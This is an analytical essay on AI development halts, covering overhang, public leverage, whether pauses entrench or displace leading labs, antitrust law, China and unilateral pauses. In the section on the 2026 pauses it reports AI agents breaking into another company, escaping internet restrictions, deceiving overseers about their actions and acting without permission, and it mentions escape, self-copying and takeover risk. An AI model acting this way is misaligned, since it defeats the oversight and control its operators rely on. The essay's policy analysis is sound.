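The transformer's history fits both findings. Its inventors trained it on a single machine with eight chips, so a strict limit would not have stopped them. But most of its advantage appears only in large models, so under such a limit they might never have learned how good it was. If large training runs were banned, researchers would probably still have plenty of ideas but struggle to tell which ones work. That should slow the decline in the table, perhaps by a lot. If the yearly improvement fell from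 threefold to 1.5-fold, eight chips would be enough after 20 years instead of seven and a half.

Governments could slow it further by restricting research itself. Peter Barnett proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is possible only because few people can advance the frontier. Researchers could frustrate this by moving to countries that refuse to take part.

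AI systems that can do the research themselves would be harder to restrict than people. If such systems existed when a halt began and people could still run them, they could look for better methods without anyone training a new large model. A halt that starts before such systems exist would therefore preserve more leverage than one that starts after.

### Overhang

Ideas that researchers cannot test during a halt, and chips that nobody may use for training, remain available afterward and add to the overhang. Opponents of a halt argue that the sudden jump in capabilities when it ends would be more dangerous than steady progress. Developers would go straight to systems much more capable than any they had tested, and the public would have no intermediate models to learn from. Several developers might also make the jump at about the same time, each afraid of being last.

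There is little direct evidence on how large the jump would be, but the figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On their scale the most capable models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods would add about 0.3 of this even if training runs stayed the same size, which leaves about 0.25 for larger runs. Let $m$ be the speed at which methods keep improving during a halt, as a fraction of their normal speed, and let $h$ be the same fraction for the growth in available hardware. After a halt of $T$ years the jump is

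$$T\,(0.3m+0.25h)$$

If a five-year halt on training slowed neither methods nor hardware, five years of progress would arrive at once when it ended. If methods improved at half their usual speed and hardware grew at a quarter of its usual speed, the jump would be nearly two years of progress, and the halt would still have delayed AI by about three years.

In this model, even the largest overhang only brings AI to where it would have been without the halt. People would still have had extra years for safety research and lawmaking, though without seeing the systems they were preparing for.

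The hardware part of the overhang also depends on people continuing to buy chips. A ban on training larger models would remove a main reason to buy chips, and Karnofsky's preferred halt would have stopped production of specialised chips. But if people could keep using existing models, demand for chips to run them might keep growing, and many of those chips can also train models. A halt designed to avoid disrupting users could therefore build up a larger overhang.

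Governments could avoid a sudden jump by restarting in steps, for instance by raising the permitted size of a training run a little every few months and testing the new models each time. This would need the same monitoring as the halt, so nobody could impose the steps if the halt ended because enforcement had collapsed. The danger from overhang is therefore much greater after a halt that fails than after one that governments end on purpose.

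### More companies at the frontier

An overhang gives more developers the means to build advanced AI. Caputo explains how the number could grow if the leading companies stopped pulling ahead. He wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that pretraining ever larger models was bringing smaller gains, and he asked what would happen if pretraining hit a ceiling:

1. Other companies reach the ceiling too, since they are usually only months or a few years behind the leaders.
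2. The leaders no longer need to buy so many of the best chips, so computing gets cheaper for everyone else.
3. Researchers leave the leading companies to start their own, because a small team now has a chance of finding the next breakthrough.
4. Investors who used to put billions into one company with predictable progress spread smaller sums over many uncertain ones.

Regulators who had relied on watching a few well-known companies would then have to watch dozens. Caputo thinks China might cope best, because its officials already keep a registry of algorithms and are used to monitoring many firms.

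AI progress has not stalled since then, so the ceiling he described has not held the leaders back. But a legal limit on training could have a similar effect. If governments banned only training runs larger than today's largest, the leaders could not scale up further, while everyone behind them could legally catch up. Over several years, a rule meant to restrain a few companies could leave many companies just below the limit, all ready to train larger models when it was lifted. Chips from data centres that went bankrupt during the halt would make catching up cheaper.

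How much public leverage weakens depends heavily on the design of the halt. A ceiling like the one Caputo had in mind lets anyone approach it, but a law can also limit how many chips newcomers buy or require a licence for smaller runs. The crowd of companies near the ceiling might not last either. Caputo expects companies to find new ways of turning computing power into progress, as they did with reasoning models, which spend more computing on each answer. The companies with the most chips would then pull ahead again, and regulators would be back to overseeing a few large companies.

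### Voters, workers, customers and investors

Control over chips is useful only if governments want to use it, and in a democracy that depends partly on voters. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. One in ten was more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80 per cent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Both surveys were done before test agents escaped in summer 2026, so they may understate concern today.

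AI companies also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Engineers can threaten to leave, customers can switch to a competitor and shareholders can sell. How much of this influence survives a halt depends on which activities stop. A company that can't train new models but still sells its existing ones keeps its staff, customers and investors, who can still put pressure on it. A secret project abroad with state funding has no customers or shareholders to lose, and its staff can't easily speak to the press.

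People who want a halt at some point disagree about whether an early one would make a later one easier. Some would wait because they fear that if governments stop AI now and nothing terrible turns out to have been close, voters will be less willing to support another halt when the danger is obvious. Waiting would also give safety researchers more advanced models to study during the halt.

Others reply that governments need practice. A first pause would force them to write definitions, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries, and they could build on that work in the next one. It would also show voters that politicians can control a technology many people regard as unstoppable. They also argue that a halt takes too long to organise for anyone to time it for the last safe moment.

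The COVID-19 pandemic gives some support to both sides. Governments and companies learned to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, but lockdowns became so unpopular that a future government would find it harder to impose them. However, lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, while a pause in training new models would disrupt very few people's if the existing models stayed available. The moratorium on recombinant DNA led to safety guidelines that lasted for decades, and biologists did not turn against caution.

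The disagreement depends on how likely people are to judge a first pause a success. Suppose the chance that governments would halt AI in a real emergency is 30 per cent now, and that it would rise to 50 per cent if people judged a first pause a success and fall to 10 per cent if they judged it a failure. A first pause would then raise the chance of an emergency halt only if people were more likely than not to judge it a success. This favours a pause with a clear purpose and a visible result, such as a tested system for inspecting data centres.

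### Losing leverage without a halt

The leverage version compares the public's power after a halt with its power today, but the public may lose much of its current power if AI development continues. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can therefore exert pressure through strikes and boycotts.

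If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and people would have less money to influence companies with. A government that raised its taxes from AI profits would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Competition would push companies to hand over more decisions to AI, and those that refused would fall behind. People could lose control in this way without any AI system rebelling, and they might not notice while the economy was growing.

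Jedlička expects public reactions to change AI's course, and he criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. His reply depends on people reacting while they still have the power to.

AI companies may also become harder to restrain as they grow richer. Peter Barnett expects them to lobby against restrictions, perhaps with persuasive AI systems of their own, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. He lists company influence as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and he classes it as reversible. He considers five of the others almost impossible to reverse: two kinds of improvement in methods, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI systems that can survive and copy themselves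 without human help.

All five are more likely if development continues than during a halt that works. The leverage version, like the version about developers, is therefore strongest against a partial halt. It also has some force against a halt announced long in advance, because states that expected a ban might stockpile unmonitored chips, one of the dangers Barnett lists.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the think tank Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean the good that people worried about AI can do with a given effort, rather than the public's power over developers. These people would probably have less influence over the leading projects in later worlds, because many of them now work at or with the leading companies. They would find it harder to reach the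 people in charge of a government project, and harder still if China took the lead.

But they would also have more money, more researchers and a better understanding of the problem. The note reports that the effective altruism community, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Over eight years, that growth would multiply its resources by two to six. The note concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if automation comes in two to ten years, and that efforts to improve the future in other ways achieve the most if it takes longer than ten.

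Two of the authors also estimated how good the future would be if no takeover occurred. Both valued the 2035 world most, at about 30 to 50 per cent above 2027 and 55 to 90 per cent above 2045. They rated the 2027 world lower because of a greater risk that a few people would seize power, and the 2045 world lower because China would have more influence. They warned that they might have ranked the worlds differently on another day.

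A halt of about eight years would seem to move the world from the first of these dates to the second, but it would not bring all the same benefits. Forethought expects a gentler final stage in the later worlds partly because AI would have proved hard to improve. A halt wouldn't make AI harder to improve, and an overhang could make the final stage faster. The effect on China would also differ, because if a halt bound both countries, Chinese developers could not use the time to overtake American ones, although Chinese chipmakers could still use it to catch up.

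## The pauses and freeze proposals of 2026: do halts displace the leaders or entrench them?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their own work. These pauses are the closest thing to direct evidence of how a halt affects today's frontier companies, and they seem to have changed little. Smaller companies objected to a general freeze because they expected it to make the leaders stronger, which contradicts the path-dependence argument.

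### What stopped, and for how long

| Date | Company | What stopped | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its largest planned run of this kind restarted on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume once it had better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
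| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Anthropic planned to start in January |

OpenAI's August pause followed the discovery that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The pause covered only parts of frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to its scores.

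In September another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and the following week it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

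OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. It hoped to train later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, so the arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI had resumed work on its most capable systems. Altman described the cancelled release as part of the normal course of business, and withdrawing a faulty product is arguably not a halt in development.

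Anthropic's six-week delay is easier to classify, because it did hold up the company's next flagship model.

### What happened to the companies that paused

The cancelled release may have weakened OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a clear advantage at the high end. In *AI #197* he reported still mostly using Opus 5.5 after trying GPT-6.2 Astra, which he found more intelligent but in many ways less useful. This is one reviewer's preference, and faults in the models explain it at least as well as the pauses do. OpenAI remained one of the leading companies.

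Mowshowitz had suggested in September that Anthropic use its advantage to slow down too. Anthropic would release a new version of Haiku, its smallest model, but hold back larger ones until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its models or another company caught up. GPT-6.2 Astra would have allowed Anthropic to end the delay within about two months.

Investors kept funding the industry. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, and in November its share sale raised a record sum, although OpenAI's two training pauses were already public. This is some evidence against wolajacy's fear that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter. In the post, wolajacy argues that investors panic easily, citing a recent crisis around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But companies could keep selling their existing models during the 2026 pauses, so investors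 had much less cause for alarm than they would in a long halt.

Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

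The companies also lost some safety-minded staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought that it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but they said they believed the real reason was their safety advocacy, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering. These departures arose from disputes about how the companies behave, so a company can lose such people without any halt.

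We can learn little about a reset from any of this. If 30 per cent of a company's experienced staff left each year, only about 4 per cent would leave during a six-week delay. With 96 per cent carry-over in the earlier urn model, the average final share of favourable influences falls from 80 per cent to just under 79. A reset is dangerous because it might remove a company's people, chips, lenders and customers, but after a six-week pause the company restarts with nearly the same ones.

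### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis signed on, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards.

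The heads of the companies were partly following their own employees. In the July letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The industry made faster progress on inspection and standards than on slowing development. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI later allowed at least some form of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. These steps could help companies verify a slowdown, but they don't require one.

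### The entrenchment objection

Companies behind the leaders saw a threat in Amodei's proposal. Allyn collected several of their objections for NPR:

- Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown arranged privately between companies would "lock in the advantage" of the few with the most computing power, capital and distribution.
- David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs and which develops open-source AI tools. He estimated that its model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected whoever had the strongest model at the start of a freeze to dominate the market.
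- Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that smaller rivals could lose the ability to compete on quality and service. They would then have to sell themselves to a leading company or close.
- Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position.

These companies have a commercial interest in keeping the race open, just as the leaders have an interest in the rules they propose. Bellamy's mechanism is still sound for one kind of freeze. Suppose a leading company releases the first model able to do a certain job, and a rival is six months behind. The rival would normally offer the same service six months later. If a two-year freeze began on the day of the release and stopped every developer where it stood, the rival would need thirty months.

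Under a common ceiling, which would ban only models more capable than today's best, the Institute of Foundation Models could keep training and catch up in about six months. The leaders would lose their advantage in quality and have to compete on price, service and reputation. Bellamy's objection is therefore a reason to prefer a ceiling to a rule that freezes each company at its current level. But a ceiling would also produce the crowd of companies near the frontier that Caputo described.

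Even if a freeze entrenches the leaders, that harm has to be weighed against the risk the freeze reduces. Grace thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much restriction, and that badly designed rules will often just slow development more than intended. People who share her view of the danger would accept several years of weaker competition, but those who mainly fear that a few companies will gain too much power have more reason to object.

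### The antitrust problem

In September 2026 four customers of AI companies sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business, formerly xAI) in a US federal court. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the subscriptions they paid for. To win, the customers would have to show that such an agreement existed. Several chief executives endorsing the same essay may not be enough, although courts can sometimes infer an agreement from what competitors say and do.

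Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had explained the danger three months earlier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the justification, including those between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing AI models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

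A good safety reason might not be enough of a legal defence. When a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and separate cases brought by individual states.

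The legal risk depends on the design of a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits what another can sell. A formal agreement between the companies is the riskiest version. The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause more reliable also help to prove that an agreement exists.

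Felstead would prefer that Congress require a pause when models cross set thresholds, because companies obeying a law wouldn't be conspiring. The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish guidance on safety agreements. A law would address part of Frosst's complaint too. He objected to a slowdown arranged in private, and legislators could hear from smaller companies before writing the rules.

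Employees might have more freedom than their employers to coordinate across companies. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander argues that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. If OpenAI's managers said they had to adopt a less transparent design before Anthropic did, organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse to build it too. He admits that workers who strike over safety issues unrelated to their working conditions could lose their legal protection against dismissal, but he thinks the companies would still hesitate to dismiss them because top AI researchers are hard to replace.

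### When each prediction holds

A halt would destroy today's leaders according to the reset argument and protect them according to the entrenchment objection. One halt can't do both to the same companies, but halts of different lengths could.

Suppose that a company has cash reserves of $K$, earns $R$ a year from its existing models and must pay $E$ a year in wages, leases and debts. If $E$ is larger than $R$, it can survive for

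$$\frac{K}{E-R}$$

years without new money. Take a small developer with $2 billion in reserves and losses of $1 billion a year, and a leader with $100 billion in reserves and losses of $20 billion a year. The first can survive for two years and the second for five. A one-year halt leaves both in place, a three-year halt removes only the smaller company, and a seven-year halt removes both unless someone rescues them. In this example a halt entrenches the leader at first and then, if it goes on long enough, becomes a reset.

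The figures are invented, but Anthropic's computing commitments, about eleven times its annual revenue, show how much depends on a company's suppliers. During a ban on training, Anthropic would save a great deal if suppliers let it cancel computing capacity it no longer needed, but might go bankrupt if they held it to every contract. Amazon, both a supplier and a large shareholder, would have a reason to compromise.

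The design of a halt matters as well as its length.

| Kind of halt | Who gains ground | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leading companies slow down | Companies just behind them | The followers have enough chips and money to continue |
| Every developer stops where it stands | Today's leaders | The halt ends before the leaders run out of money |
| Nobody may exceed today's best model | Followers, until they reach the limit | They can afford to keep training |
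| All training stops for many years | Richer owners, states or new companies | The leaders cannot live on their existing products |

The first row describes a worry that Anthropic itself holds. Felstead quotes its view that a company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. Anthropic also warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. Cohere and the Institute of Foundation Models, by contrast, fear that a freeze would stop them from catching up.

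An opponent of halting can't argue that the same proposal would both displace the leaders and entrench them. If a two-year freeze would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would also keep the companies with the best safety grades in front, which people who make the developer version of the path-dependence argument should count as a benefit. Someone who fears concentrated power could oppose a short freeze and still find a reset attractive, depending on who would take over.

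### If China does not stop

The entrenchment objection assumes that a freeze covers the followers as well as the leaders, but American officials mostly worry about a halt that leaves out China. Allyn reports that Trump called China the only one happy about warnings that AI could go rogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

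In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander complains that opponents keep answering a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were a unilateral one. Under a mutual pause, both countries would stop training new models but continue using existing ones. He accepts that China might refuse to join or might cheat, and considers those objections worth debating.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is also a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models. A six-week American pause would use up about a fifth of that lead if Chinese developers continued at their current pace. During a longer halt, they would reach the present American frontier in about seven months, or fourteen if they moved at half that pace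 because they had no newer American models to copy.

Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed that the US and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until they can ensure that people will keep control of advanced AI. Amodei would accept an agreement with China only if it had "ironclad verifiability" or was so limited that cheating couldn't threaten a country's military survival. Under the second condition, an agreement could start with small commitments before anyone has worked out how to verify compliance.

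Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The talks produced a continuing dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, but no freeze. Both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

The same article reports that in October more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer halt, a pause in training of about ten years. To enforce it, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, believe this could work because so few companies control the chip supply chain.

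Such a halt would fall between a freeze and a reset. Today's companies could keep selling their models for ten years, which would help them survive. But their training chips would wear out or become obsolete, and factories would need time to start making them again. Governments could then choose who got the first new chips. The plan could therefore preserve the companies while greatly reducing their head start, and it would give the public more control over the restart than a ban that left many training chips in storage.

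*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports a conversation with a more pessimistic observer, antra of Anima Labs. In antra's view, someone would break any ban on training within three or four years. Small groups could already do research on more capable AI, but they rarely try because they expect the frontier companies to get there first. A halt would remove that deterrent, and the threat of regulation would make computing power "scatter instantly" into grey and black markets.

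This could plausibly displace the leaders, because their dominance does discourage some competitors. But antra offers no evidence for the three-to-four-year limit. The argument also depends partly on values, since antra sees good in some futures where people lose power to AI but many kinds of minds flourish. Someone who considers such futures a catastrophe would accept more risk from a pause to avoid them.

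### Should one company stop alone?

Alexander returned to the subject in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes Alexander's definition of it as the view that companies worried about AI should stop even if they expect others to continue, that their worried employees should resign, and that a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

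Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause. But he expects that effort to fail and wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises the fallback in four steps:

1. The companies that care most about safety widen their lead as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
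3. They turn all their efforts to making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Plan C is a strategy based on the developer version of the path-dependence argument. If safety-minded companies stop now, nobody will be able to carry it out. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. But Mowshowitz doubts that a few more resignations or warnings would harm Plan C much, and thinks reasonable ones might even help it.

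Alexander gave a very good version of Plan C a more than 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka objected that it was wild to expect a single group to work out how to control superintelligence with a lead of six to twelve months. The second step also has a practical weakness, because it requires competing companies to agree to stop, and antitrust law makes such agreements risky.

Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. Alexander once argued that people should prefer methods, such as logical debate, that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Racing ahead because one trusts oneself works equally well whether or not one is right, and American nationalists use nearly the same reasoning about beating China. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he preferred a mutual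 pause that included governments, followed by a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that a single frontier company could begin without giving up the race for good. The company would announce that it had stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. It would move the staff involved to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume training.

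A company can start this kind of pause more easily than a coordinated one because it can define the halt to suit its own teams and projects. Other companies and governments could help tighten the definition later. Felstead's account suggests that the antitrust risk would be small because there is no agreement between competitors.

A company that paused in this way would keep its staff and continue to earn money from its products, so the main thing it could lose is part of its lead. If it led by three months and waited two months for others to follow, it would still be one month ahead when it resumed, assuming its rivals had kept their usual pace. The path-dependence argument is therefore weak against a pause that ends before the company loses its lead.

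Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to get than an immediate pause. A company that makes the promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. This is a good point against conditional promises like Anthropic's, but Irving's plan has a similar difficulty, because a company that has paused must judge whether its rivals have followed.

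The events of 2026 show how hard that judgement could be. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship in November. OpenAI might reasonably have seen Anthropic's delay as a response to its own pause, an independent decision, or too little to count. A company using Irving's method would need to announce in advance what its rivals had to stop and how long it would wait for them.

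### Restraint and concentrated power

In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, distinguished two ways for one company or country to hold back. In "burning a lead", it slows down but stays in front, so the time available depends on how far ahead it is. In "dropping out of the race", it slows down even though others will overtake it, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity, even if someone else will take that risk. Irving's version begins like burning a lead and ends before it becomes dropping out.

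A lead is useful only if the company can keep it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, supports a pause in frontier research until security and safety methods improve. But he warns that powerful systems could leak or be stolen if a company delayed releasing them, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Rivals could also steal the techniques for building them. A company with weak security could help others overtake it even after it stopped training, so better security is one of the most useful preparations for a halt.

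Carlsmith thinks restraint by one party tends to concentrate power less than collective restraint does. To enforce an international halt, somebody has to inspect data centres, punish cheating and decide which research may continue. He wants safety research to continue, because a halt is meant to give it more time, and that research may need advanced models. Those allowed to use the models would then have a capability that everyone else had to give up. A halt might therefore entrench a small group through its exemptions, even if it treated all commercial companies equally.

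He also worries that restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments, provoke a political backlash or create an overhang. He still supports "building the brakes", meaning the ability to stop if the evidence becomes strong enough. He argues that if some realistic futures require a halt for humanity to survive, a society with no way to halt has in effect planned to die in those futures. But he accepts that the downsides of actually stopping might sometimes be too great.

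Carlsmith's simple model of two competing countries explains why such preparation can change what others do. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country does, it is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. Give extinction a value of 0, a surviving world led by your country a value of 1, and a surviving world with shared leadership a value of $w$. If the other country holds back, rushing has an expected value of 0.5 and waiting has one of $0.9w$. Waiting is better when

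$$w>\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx0.56$$

So your country should wait unless it thinks a shared world would be little more than half as good as one it led. But if the other country rushes, waiting is worth at most 0.4, even if your country would be just as happy with a world led by its rival, while rushing is worth 0.5 if your country finishes first.

Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Carlsmith points out that a stag hunt has its own path dependence. Leaders who assume that their rivals will never stop give those rivals a reason to keep going, while a visible and credible willingness to stop makes cooperation more likely. A leader who thinks AI poses no serious danger might still rush ahead regardless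 of what the others did.
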